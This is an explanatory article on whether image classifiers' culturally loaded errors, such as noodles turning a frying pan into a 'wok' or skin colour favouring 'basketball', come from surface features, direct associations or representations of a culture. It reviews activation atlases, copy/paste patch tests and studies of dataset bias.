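# Cultural stereotypes and surface cues in image classifiers: the evidence and how to test for them

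## What it would mean for a classifier to use a cultural stereotype

An image classifier is a computer model that scores a photograph against each label in a fixed list. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, pasted a picture of noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, which pushed one well-known classifier towards the label "wok". The classifier may have linked noodles with China and China with woks, as a person might, or it may only have learned that photographs of woks often contain long pale strands.

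Both accounts explain the mistake equally well. To tell them apart, we need to know something about how a classifier arrives at its labels, and to decide what "stereotype" can mean when nobody holds the belief.

### How a classifier learns its labels

The classifier in the noodle example, InceptionV1, is a neural network: a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer of the network computes new numbers, the activations, from those of the layer before. At the end stands one raw score for each label, the logit. The last step is a plain weighted sum. If h is the list of activations in the final layer, the logit of label c is

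z_c = w_c · h + b_c

where w_c holds the weights for that label and b_c is a constant. A second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raising the logit for one label therefore lowers the probability of the others. With a logit of 6 for "frying pan" and 5 for "wok", "frying pan" is about 2.7 times as probable as "wok". Adding 2 to the logit for "wok" makes it about 2.7 times as probable as "frying pan".

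Training sets the network's weights. For each training photograph, the network computes a probability for each label, and the training procedure computes a penalty, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label y. After each batch of photographs, the procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The penalty depends only on p_y, so the network can learn to use any regularity in the pixels that raises p_y.

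InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard. It has 1,281,167 training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and between 732 and 1,300 photographs per label. The organisers entered each category's name into several image search engines, in English and in other languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Crowd workers then confirmed that the object was in the picture. The labels are rarely wrong, and a manual check of 1,500 test photographs found five errors. But for a photograph labelled "wok", for example, the workers confirmed only that it showed a wok. They did not record the food in it, the person holding it or the kitchen around it, though these were also part of the training data.

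Researchers can partly inspect what happens between pixels and logits. Carter and colleagues found that early layers of InceptionV1 respond to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things that many labels share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers to combinations close to the labels themselves. They also found activations in a middle layer that respond to people, although very few ImageNet labels name a kind of person. These activations support labels for things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". So a network can form an internal representation of something absent from its label list if it helps with the labels on that list. These findings do not establish whether any network of this type forms one for a country.

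A vision-language model learns from images and text together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an early and influential example trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers in a shared space. For each batch of N pairs, training moves the N true pairs closer together in that space and the N² − N false pairings further apart. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes the candidate labels as text, encodes them, and picks the one closest to the image. Anyone can change the labels without retraining the model. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard fixed-label classifier, without using any of ImageNet's training photographs. Many later vision-language models also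 answer questions about an image in sentences.

This difference in training material matters a lot for cultural associations, because captions name countries, cuisines and peoples. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's image-caption pairs by searching for 500,000 terms, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, which includes the names of countries. None of ImageNet's 1,000 labels names a country. Matching pictures to captions therefore rewards CLIP directly for representing China, while a fixed-label classifier could develop such a representation only as a by-product.

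### Shortcuts and spurious cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its example is a network that identifies cows by detecting grass. The network can score well because most photographs of cows show grass, but it fails on a cow standing on a beach. Grass is a spurious cue because it tends to appear with the label but isn't part of what "cow" means.

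The pictures behind this example come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial tagging service on three photographs. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an Alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two beach scenes. Three photographs prove little, but the paper has stronger evidence from wildlife cameras. A classifier's error rate was 19% at camera sites that were in its training data and 41% at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered both rates, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole explanation.

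Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons were in the other two. The network could solve the task by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and no test on similar pictures could show which rule it used. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. The frying pan poses the same problem, because several rules give the same answers on ordinary photographs and only unusual photographs can distinguish them.

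A spurious cue can reflect a real pattern in the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong the correlation is. Some of these correlations exist outside the dataset, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from sampling, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The link between noodles and woks could come from either source or both, since people do cook noodles in woks and the search engines may have exaggerated how often.

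A network may rely on the cue even when the object itself is in view, partly because the cue is easier to learn. Training tends to find simple predictors first, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual penalty does little to make a network keep learning once it has one. The survey adds that the spurious feature can be the better predictor in the data at hand when the intended feature varies more from picture to picture. A wok full of noodles is a plausible example, since the noodles are in plain view but cover much of the curved base that distinguishes a wok from a frying pan.

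### Three explanations of the same error

Here, an error is "culturally loaded" if a person would be tempted to explain it by a belief about a culture. At least three mechanisms could produce such an error.

The cue may work as a **surface feature**, meaning a texture, colour, shape or local pattern that one can describe without mentioning any culture. The classifier would then respond to the noodles only as strands.

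The network may have a **direct association** between a label and a group cue, meaning a visible sign that people read as marking ethnicity, nationality or culture, such as skin colour, dress or a flag. In this case, the network detects noodles and links them to "wok" without representing a country or a culture in between.

The error may instead come from **inference through a culture**, in which the noodles activate an internal representation of China or East Asia, and that representation raises the logit for "wok".

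The accounts part ways when one swaps the cue for something else.

| Explanation | Same look, no cultural meaning (a tangle of yarn) | Same culture, different look (a Chinese shop sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface feature | "Wok" still rises | No rise |
| Direct association | Little or no rise | No rise, unless the sign has its own link to "wok" |
| Inference through a culture | Little or no rise | "Wok" rises |

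The explanations in the table can be hard to tell apart. Skin colour is a group cue, but a network that responds to brown as readily on a wall as on a face is using a surface feature. Several direct associations together can also look like an inference. If photographs of woks often contained noodles, chopsticks and Chinese lettering, a network could learn a separate link from each to "wok" without representing China at all. More than one explanation can apply to the same error, because a logit is a sum and several routes can contribute to it at once, so it may be more useful to ask how much each route adds.

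When the evidence does not settle which explanation is right, Geirhos and colleagues favour the simpler one. They adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set out in 1903 for the study of animals: researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. Under that rule, the strands are the first explanation to consider and China is the last. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on the higher-level explanation, but it is not evidence about any particular network, and what looks simple to a person may not be simple for a network to learn. Networks reuse internal features across many labels, so one feature that helps with woks, temples and kimonos could be easier to learn than a dozen separate links between cues and labels.

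### What "stereotype" can mean here

Schneider (2004), in *The Psychology of Stereotyping*, traces the word "stereotype" to the solid metal plates that printers used, and its modern sense to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1922 of the pictures people carry in their heads. Psychologists have since defined it in many ways, but the common core is a belief that links a group of people with some attribute. Earlier writers usually added that the belief must be false, and often that it was hostile. Schneider reports that most modern theorists no longer require the belief to be false, even if they think many stereotypes are wrong. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, give one of the shortest definitions, the association of a social group with a trait. They distinguish this from an attitude, which is an association with something good or bad.

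Some of this applies to a classifier. An association is a tendency for one thing to bring up another, and activations and logits can be associated in this sense. All a classifier does with a photograph is apply generalisations to a single case, which requires neither hostility nor a false generalisation. Belief is harder to attribute to a classifier, because a person can state a stereotype, defend it, and sometimes drop it in the face of evidence, while a network that outputs only 1,000 scores can do none of these things. If a stereotype links a group with an attribute, the model must also represent the group internally, and both the surface feature and the direct association lack such a representation.

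The definition could be broader. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes three imagined evaluators who reject the same woman for graduate study in mathematics. The first believes that women are worse at abstract thought and has written books arguing this. The second professes equality but automatically associates women with being bad at mathematics. The third is a program that compares applicants with past successes, most of them men. Johnson argues that all three have the same social bias because each goes from the applicant's sex to a judgment of her suitability, and that the program needs no belief-like representation of a stereotype to do so. By this standard, a direct association with a group cue is a social bias, which seems a correct use of "bias". For "cultural stereotype", the stricter definition is more useful because it makes a claim about the inside of the model that an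 experiment can refute: the model represents a country or culture, and its classification depends on that representation.

Whether people would recognise the error as a stereotype is a separate question, which has to be answered by asking them. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 participants which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically associated with men or with women. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, were marked as stereotypes by more than half of those asked about them. Another 18 were marked by no one, including the keyboard, which earlier researchers had treated as stereotypically male. Of the reasons participants gave for their choices, 45% were plain descriptions (women are often seen with handbags), 22% concerned an occupation or role, and 11% concerned a trait. The study covered gender in the United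 States, so it provides no direct evidence about woks. But its results are a reason not to call every link between an object and a group a stereotype just because a researcher finds it suggestive.

### Why the mechanism matters

The three explanations call for different repairs. If the network links noodle strands to woks, training it on photographs of noodles in frying pans and of woks holding other food should weaken the link. If it has tied a label to a group cue such as skin colour, the training set needs to show that cue with many labels, for instance by including people of every skin colour with every kind of object. If it infers the label from a representation of a culture, the link would be harder to remove, because rebalancing one cue would leave others that activate the same representation. Geirhos and colleagues cite a related case from outside computer vision, a hiring tool at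 Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, since the model could still infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

The two networks would also fail on different images. A network that relies on strands should fail on rope and yarn, which affects no particular group of people. One that relies on a representation of China could fail on any photograph with a Chinese setting, even if its cues never appeared with a wok in training. A test set built around noodles would miss nearly all of those failures.

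Errors caused by a surface feature can still do harm. In further experiments, Wang and colleagues showed participants image-search results with planted errors, but did not examine why a model might make them. Errors that reinforced a stereotype produced more negative feelings than neutral ones, and more so among women than men, although the team found little immediate change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. A family whose photographs are repeatedly mislabelled gets the same wrong labels whether the model is responding to a texture or to a representation of the family's country.

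## Noodles that turn a frying pan into a wok

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues mapped what InceptionV1 responds to. Without looking for it, they found a noodle-like texture in the part of the map that separates "wok" from "frying pan". The map also shows which other labels that texture supports, which is the best clue so far to what the network had learned.

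### How an activation atlas works

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same neurons to every small region of an image and produces a separate list of activations for each region. Carter and colleagues ran one million ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept one list from each photograph, taken at a random position away from the edges. For a typical layer, this gave them a million lists of about 512 numbers.

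An algorithm called UMAP then placed each list on a flat sheet, with similar lists close together. The researchers drew a grid over the sheet and averaged the lists within each cell. To see what each average represented, they used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until the network's activations for it point in the same direction as the average. Each cell of the atlas holds one of these images, which are often dreamlike, and a person has to decide what they depict.

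The atlas also estimates which labels each cell supports. If h is a list of activations at one position and z_c is the logit of label c, the attribution of h to c is

h · ∂z_c/∂h

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the logit rises as each activation increases. Suppose one activation has the value 3 and the logit for "wok" rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in that activation. The activation then contributes 0.6 to "wok", and the attribution is the sum of these contributions over all the activations. In the last layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so the calculation is exact apart from a constant. In earlier layers, it is an approximation that depends on the rest of the photograph. Averaging over a cell reduces that dependence.

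To compare two labels, Carter and colleagues kept the activations that contributed substantially to them. They plotted the difference between the two attributions from left to right and grouped similar activations vertically. Evidence for "frying pan" is on one side of the plot and evidence for "wok" is on the other, while activations near the middle support both labels about equally.

### Noodles, air tanks and baseballs

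OpenAI, whose researchers built the atlas with colleagues at Google, described its frying pans as more squarish and its woks as rounder and deeper, which looks like a sensible distinction. But the food differed too, and the wok side included something that resembled noodles. Carter and colleagues therefore pasted noodles into the photograph of a frying pan.

This is a copy/paste test, in which one inserts part of one natural image into another and checks whether the label changes. In the article's comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side contained a round, shiny, metallic feature that strongly supported the label "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one feature responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink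 mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues reported that the noodles were less effective than the other patches at lowering the original label. They had expected this because the noodle pictures lay closer to the middle of the plot, where the two attributions differ less.

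In a wider test, the researchers tried ten patches for each pair of labels, each on 1,000 training photographs with the starting label. The classifier switched to the intended label about two times in five. This rose to about one in two when the researchers picked the best of the four corners and the most effective size, though that gives every patch several attempts at each photograph. OpenAI reported that noodles in a corner worked 45% of the time, and the most effective patches up to 93% of the time.

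A patch also covers part of the picture, and hiding the handle of a frying pan might be enough to stop the classifier from labelling it a frying pan. Carter and colleagues therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise that hides just as much. This is a good control for covering, but noise resembles nothing in a kitchen, so the comparison can't show whether the effect depends on noodles or on cooked food in general, which may also be linked with "wok". Putting rice or a fried egg in the same corner would have tested this.

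The team acknowledged that many comparisons reveal no usable patch, that some features in the atlas have no effect when pasted in, and that the tests covered only one network.

### What "carbonara" suggests about the noodles

The noodle pictures in the atlas had a strong attribution to "carbonara", ImageNet's label for an Italian dish of spaghetti with egg, cheese and cured pork. This counts against the idea that the network had linked the noodles with China. Activations that encoded Chinese food would do little to identify an Italian dish, so training would have given them little weight for "carbonara". Activations that encode pale strands would help to identify both "carbonara" and "wok". The attribution also counts against a direct association between noodles and Chinese cooking, because the network seems to have used much the same activations for noodles and spaghetti.

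A feature often helps with one label while supporting another more strongly. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, windows contribute to "fireboat" but contribute even more to "streetcar". The network recognises a fireboat by combining windows with cranes and water. Noodle strands could similarly be one of several features that contribute to "wok".

However, the argument has a gap. ImageNet has no label for chow mein, ramen or any other Asian noodle dish, so "carbonara" was the obvious label for noodles to support. The attribution to "carbonara" would probably have been strong even in a network that did represent Chinese food. A patch of noodles could also activate both a representation of strands, which supports "carbonara", and a representation of Chinese food, which supports "wok". The atlas averages all the activations in a cell, so it would not necessarily separate the two.

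Carter and colleagues did not replace the noodles with something that looks similar, such as spaghetti, or with something Chinese that looks different. The surface feature is the best-supported explanation, but without such a comparison the other two remain possible.

The baseball example is useful because nobody would attribute that error to a belief about sharks. It shows that a visual resemblance between two unrelated things is enough to change a label, and that a person can find the resemblance with an atlas.

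Baseballs and sharks hardly ever appear together, so the whale error must come from a feature that the network uses for both. Noodles and woks, however, do appear together, and Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. Counting the training photographs that show noodles would be an easy way to check this, but the article includes no such count. OpenAI called the noodles "correlated, but not causal" and added that such errors have a similar structure to problems of fairness and bias.

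### Five people look at a "wok" feature

Salient Imagenet, a University of Maryland project, asked crowd workers to judge five internal features behind each label. The workers looked at three kinds of visualisation for each feature and decided whether the feature was core, meaning part of the object, or spurious.

Salient Imagenet's website publishes the workers' full answers for one feature of "wok". Three of the five workers said the feature focused on a separate object, because the highlighted area was on the food. A fourth wrote that it was on the main dish, and counted this as the main object. The fifth saw the highlight on the vessel, and was slightly less confident than the others. If "main dish" means the food, four of the five saw the highlight in the same place and disagreed only about whether a wok's contents count as part of the wok.

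So food contributed to "wok" in this project's network too. But the workers mentioned neither noodles nor any country in their explanations, and "food" could mean any fried food.

A highlight shows where a feature is active, but the cause may lie elsewhere in the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced features of CLIP back to the parts of the image that caused them. These often differed from the parts where the features were most active. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose. The team confirmed its causal maps by inserting patches. The problem is worse in CLIP's type of network, where every region draws on the whole image, than in a convolutional network. But regions in the later layers of a convolutional network also take in large parts of the picture, so a highlight on the food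 could depend partly on the rim around it.

### Searching for patches automatically

To find a patch with an atlas, a person has to notice a texture, guess what it is and look for a photograph of it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator for the first step. Their program adjusts the generator's internal activations until the generator produces a feature that makes a classifier confuse one chosen label with another, whatever photograph the feature appears in. The researchers then look for familiar objects in these artificial features and paste in real photographs of them.

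To turn bees into flies, the generator produced coloured balls, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. The classifier, a ResNet50, gave "bee" a probability of 55% for one photograph. When the researchers pasted in a traffic light, it gave "fly" 97%. The published examples are the six most successful of 50 photographs, so they do not show how often this works. For comparison, the team used an approach inspired by the atlas to generate images that represent "fly" in general, and saw little in them that resembled a traffic light. Their own method takes the starting photographs into account, so it can find what must be added to a bee in particular.

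The same team tested a repair on five pairs of labels, including "frying pan" and "wok". They trained the classifier on 1,024 images per pair, half of which contained artificial features. On images with artificial patches, its accuracy in telling frying pans from woks rose by 68 percentage points. The team pointed out that training against one kind of attack does not guarantee protection against others. Real noodles might therefore still have affected its answers.

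Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the rest of the search. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), takes a starting label and a target label, such as "frying pan" and "wok", and works as follows:

1. The image generator produces 30 artificial patches that push photographs of the starting label towards the target. The program keeps the best ten.
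2. The program runs these ten and 265,457 candidate images through the classifier, a ResNet18, and records the activations in the layer before the logits.
3. It compares each candidate with each artificial patch by cosine similarity, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u and v are the two lists of activations. A value of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. It keeps the 300 closest candidates, leaving out any for which the classifier already ranks the target among its top ten labels.
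4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the starting label and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The exclusion in the third step matters because pasting a photograph of a wok into one of a frying pan would reveal nothing. The exclusion is imperfect, though. When the team searched for patches that turn a hippopotamus into an Indian elephant, the program returned African elephants.

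A patch's success rate is the share of photographs that receive the target label with the patch, minus the share that receive that label without the patch. The team first tried SNAFUE on all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of, three of them from Carter and colleagues. It found working patches for every one, and in most cases they resembled the ones people had found by hand. So the weaknesses behind the atlas examples are not limited to InceptionV1.

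They then searched more widely, pairing each of the 1,000 labels with the five that the classifier most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 resulting patches, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded on at least half of the photographs. For comparison, the team cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target itself and screened them in the same way. Of these, 10.4% reached the same level, so patches meant to show something else were about two-thirds as likely to work. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph.

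Switching between unrelated labels was much harder. Casper and colleagues tried to get ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although 54% of the patches worked on at least one.

The noodle patch changes the label from "frying pan" to "wok" when it closes the gap between their logits, which is often small. The same change in logits would not relabel a photograph of a cardigan if "wok" started far behind. The 45% flip rate therefore reflects how similar the two pans are as well as how strongly noodles count towards "wok". The change in the "wok" logit would be a better measure of the link between noodles and "wok".

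### Biased photographs or shared features

Casper and colleagues sorted the failures that SNAFUE found into two kinds. Some come from bias in the dataset. Cats made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles, presumably because the training photographs often show cats with cartons and children with tricycles. Others come from features that the classifier fails to tell apart. It treated black-and-white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs.

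The distinction is useful because the repairs differ. More varied photographs of cartons should help with the cats, whereas a network that confuses birds with killer whales needs training that requires it to learn a finer feature. SNAFUE finds patches that work but does not make this distinction, so the researchers judged from the pictures why the patches worked. In some cases they could not tell. The patches that made the network classify a redbone as a vizsla, another brown dog breed, contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and any of these might have been responsible.

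The effect of noodles probably has two causes. The network seems not to distinguish noodles from spaghetti because they share features, and strands probably count towards "wok" because of what the training photographs contain. Neither cause requires the network to have a representation of China.

The word "noodles" may also misdescribe the cue. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 false associations in a classifier, such as teaching it to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada". They showed the output of nine visualisation methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick the planted cue from eight options. SNAFUE and the generator-based methods were among the best, but no single method enabled people to find the cue more than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Planted associations also tend to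 be unusually strong, so real ones may be harder to identify. A noodle-like texture in an atlas suggests a good hypothesis, and pasting in real noodles confirms that they have an effect, but the classifier may be responding to a property that noodles share with other things.

### Newer networks

Research from 2024 and 2025 applied related methods to newer networks, though with objects other than woks. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) studied ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier trained more extensively than the standard ResNet50. Their tool collects the image pieces that most activate each neuron and places them in the shared image-text space of a model like CLIP, so a researcher can search the network's neurons by typing a phrase.

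The team described some of the neurons that mattered for the label "ox" as "Indian person", "palm tree" and "cart". To test these cues, the team generated images of them without an ox. They then measured how well the "ox" logit separated these images from real photographs of oxen, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. With one cue at a time, the score stayed above 0.98. When the images showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five labels for more than half of them.

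The researchers named the "Indian person" neuron by looking at the images that activate it, so it may not be the internal representation that inference through a culture requires. The neuron also mattered for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", perhaps only because Indian people often appear in those photographs. The paper gives the same layer and neuron number for a feature that responds to long-furred animals on green grass, so either the number is a mistake or the neuron responds to both. The combined effect of the three cues is also what one would expect if three direct associations added up.

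Features that serve several labels may be less common in networks trained for longer. Dreyer and colleagues found that the standard ResNet50 used one mop-like feature for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat, while ResNet50v2 had a separate feature for the dog. A newer classifier might also separate noodles from spaghetti, which would remove the clue that "carbonara" provided. A separate noodle feature would not stop the classifier from using noodles as evidence for a wok, just as ResNet50v2 still used carts as evidence for an ox.

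Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that single neurons in CLIP, too, often correspond to unrelated things, such as ships and cars. They used these overlaps to generate many images that mislead the model, much as the baseball misled InceptionV1.

The search for cues no longer needs a person at every step. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a language model that can generate and edit images for this. The agent proposes a cue and tests it. It then checks its conclusion on two new sets of images, one with the cue and one without, and starts again if the tested model's scores on the two sets do not differ enough. It found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, a detector for driving scenes, relies on crosswalks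 to detect pedestrians.

Li and colleagues measured the agent's accuracy on 130 test models with cues they had built in. It did less well with unusual cues, such as an apron detector that scores higher when the wearer is a man, probably because its language model steers the search toward familiar associations. This is a serious weakness when testing for cultural cues, because the agent may check a stereotype first, such as woks in Chinese kitchens, and then stop. In ten further models with two cues each, the agent identified both cues in 80% of cases when the model required both together, but in only 20% when either was enough. A classifier that responded to either noodles or Chinese lettering would belong to the second group.

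## Skin colour as a cue for basketballs and guns

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) reported an error in which an ImageNet classifier seemed to treat the presence of a Black person as evidence for the label "basketball". This is closer to what people usually mean by a stereotype than the frying pan case, because the cue was skin colour, which is a group cue, rather than food. It is also harder to test, because nobody can cut a skin colour out of one photograph and paste it into another the way Carter and colleagues did with noodles.

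### Prototypes and criticisms

Stock and Cisse wanted to know which basketball photographs their classifier, a ResNet-101, had learned to treat as typical. They used adversarial examples, which are photographs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier changes its answer. Training shifts the weights to lower the penalty −log p_y, whereas the attack leaves the weights alone and shifts every pixel a tiny step in the direction that raises it:

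x_new = x + ε · sign(∇_x(−log p_y))

Here x is the photograph, y its correct label and ε the size of the step. The program repeats the step up to ten times. In a test on 20 labels with ε = 0.001, the attack cut the network's accuracy from 77% to 8%.

A photograph that keeps its label after all ten steps is a prototype, and one that loses it after a single step is a criticism. The number of steps roughly measures how much higher the network scores "basketball" than the next label, so it depends on the evidence for other labels as well as the evidence for "basketball". A photograph of a basketball game in a school gym could be a criticism because it looks a lot like volleyball, even if it contains everything that the network associates with basketball.

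Stock and Cisse tested whether these examples help people understand a label. Each crowd worker saw six labels, each illustrated by six photographs, and assigned a new photograph to one of the labels. Workers who saw prototypes and criticisms were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for workers who saw randomly chosen photographs. Each figure has an uncertainty of about three percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

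For "basketball", the two researchers counted the people in the photographs:

| Photographs | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs for "basketball" | 53% | about 55% |
| Prototypes | about 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because one photograph may show both Black and white people. The training photographs were close to balanced, but the prototypes showed Black people more often than white people, and the criticisms showed the reverse. Stock and Cisse concluded that the network had learned a biased representation of the label, in which pictures with Black people are prototypical.

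They looked at what they call a reduced subset of prototypes and criticisms but do not give its size. The percentages would fit as few as nineteen photographs (seven and four out of nine prototypes, and nine and two out of ten criticisms), but they would fit larger samples equally well. Even with only nineteen photographs, a gap between seven in nine and two in ten would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, provided that the researchers did not choose the subset with the result in mind. The difference is therefore probably real, but this does not show that skin colour caused it. A network that ignored skin colour would produce the same table if the Black players in these photographs were more often professionals in a bright arena, with lettered jerseys and a visible ball.

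### Pairs of photographs from the internet

To deal with this problem, Stock and Cisse searched the internet for pairs of similar photographs in which the main visible difference was the skin colour of the people. The network labelled every photograph with a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels. (They add that pictures of Asian people dressed in red very often came out as "ping-pong ball".)

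Stock and Cisse show the pairs in a single figure. They chose them by hand and do not report how many they tried, so these may be the most striking cases. They also report only the top label, which, as with the frying pan and the wok, does not measure how much the cue contributes. A different top label is also not always a mistake. In the same paper, crowd workers accepted more than half of the network's supposed errors on ImageNet, mostly because the photograph also contained the object the network had named.

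Stock and Cisse also use LIME to explain a single correct "basketball" prediction. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar colour, hides random combinations of them, and estimates how much each patch adds to the label's score. According to the main text, the most important patches show the player's jersey and skin colour, but the caption to the same picture lists the writing on the jersey and then the ball. The patches around a jersey will usually include some skin, so this example does little to separate the effect of skin colour from that of the jersey.

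Even if the colour itself matters, the network may be responding to it as a surface feature rather than to people. Basketballs are orange-brown and many courts have wooden floors, so a network could learn that large areas of warm brown count towards "basketball", and brown skin would add to those areas. One could test this with photographs of wooden panelling or brown leather, but Stock and Cisse did not.

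### How many cues come with a group cue

It is very hard to find two photographs that differ only in the group a person belongs to. The best measurements of this problem concern gender. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wanted to find out which parts of a picture are correlated with gender. Using two large collections of everyday photographs, COCO and OpenImages, they trained a classifier to predict whether annotators had described the person in a photograph as male or female, and then removed more and more of the photograph.

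Their score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random photograph of a woman as more "female" than a random photograph of a man. Guessing gives 50%. On COCO, the results were:

| What the classifier saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline blanked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
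| The person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| A rectangle showing only the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| The average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 58.0% |

The average colour of a photograph, expressed as three numbers, therefore carries some information about the gender of the person in it. Meister and colleagues attribute this to the many pictures of men on grassy sports fields and the many close-ups of women, generally with lighter skin. On average, people described as female filled 18% of the picture and people described as male filled 13%. Skateboards and ties were cues for men, and handbags and hair dryers were cues for women. Ten objects picked at random from COCO's list of 80 were enough for a score of 58%.

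The team makes no causal claims and did not study race, and a classifier trained for another task may not use any of these correlations. But if photographs of Black and white basketball players differ in even a few such ways, matching them by eye for pose and setting will leave other differences, such as the lighting, the distance from the camera or the lettering on a shirt. Face recognition researchers have had the same problem. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes how comparisons between African American and Caucasian faces confounded skin tone with face shape, and probably with hairstyle.

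Meister and colleagues examined an earlier method for deleting pixels that reveal gender, and found that 77% of the deleted pixels were in the background rather than on the person.

### Balance within a label and balance between labels

Stock and Cisse suggest that a network may connect Black people with basketball, even when its basketball photographs show Black and white people about equally often, because Black people may be more common under "basketball" than under the other labels. They left this explanation for later work, but a small calculation shows how it would work.

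The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels with 1,000 photographs each. Of the photographs labelled "basketball", 500 show a Black person and 500 show a white person. Each of the other 999 labels has, on average, 20 photographs of a Black person, 200 of a white person and 780 with no people.

| | Black person | White person |
|---|---|---|
| "Basketball" | 500 | 500 |
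| All other labels | 19,980 | 199,800 |
| Share that are "basketball" | 2.4% | 0.25% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result from the probabilities:

P(basketball | Black person) = P(Black person | basketball) × P(basketball) / P(Black person) = 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.02048 ≈ 0.024

A photograph of a Black person is thus about ten times as likely to be labelled "basketball" as a photograph of a white person, although the two groups appear equally often under that label. Training rewards the network for using this difference, because the average penalty, −log p_y, is lowest when the network's probabilities match the actual shares in the training data.

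How much skin colour changes a prediction depends on the other evidence in the photograph. A Black person is 25 times as common under "basketball" as under another label (0.5 against 0.02), and a white person 2.5 times as common (0.5 against 0.2). If skin colour adds information beyond the other cues, a well-calibrated network multiplies the odds of "basketball" by these factors. Suppose the ball is half hidden and everything except the person's skin suggests "basketball" with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A Black player raises the odds to 25 to 4 and the probability to 86%, which is enough for the label. A white player raises them to 2.5 to 4 and 38%, which may not be enough.

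If the other evidence had favoured "basketball" at 99%, both photographs would get the label. A network with this bias would still classify most white players correctly, because the bias would decide the label only in doubtful photographs. This fits the prototypes and criticisms well, since the attack shows which photographs were close to doubtful.

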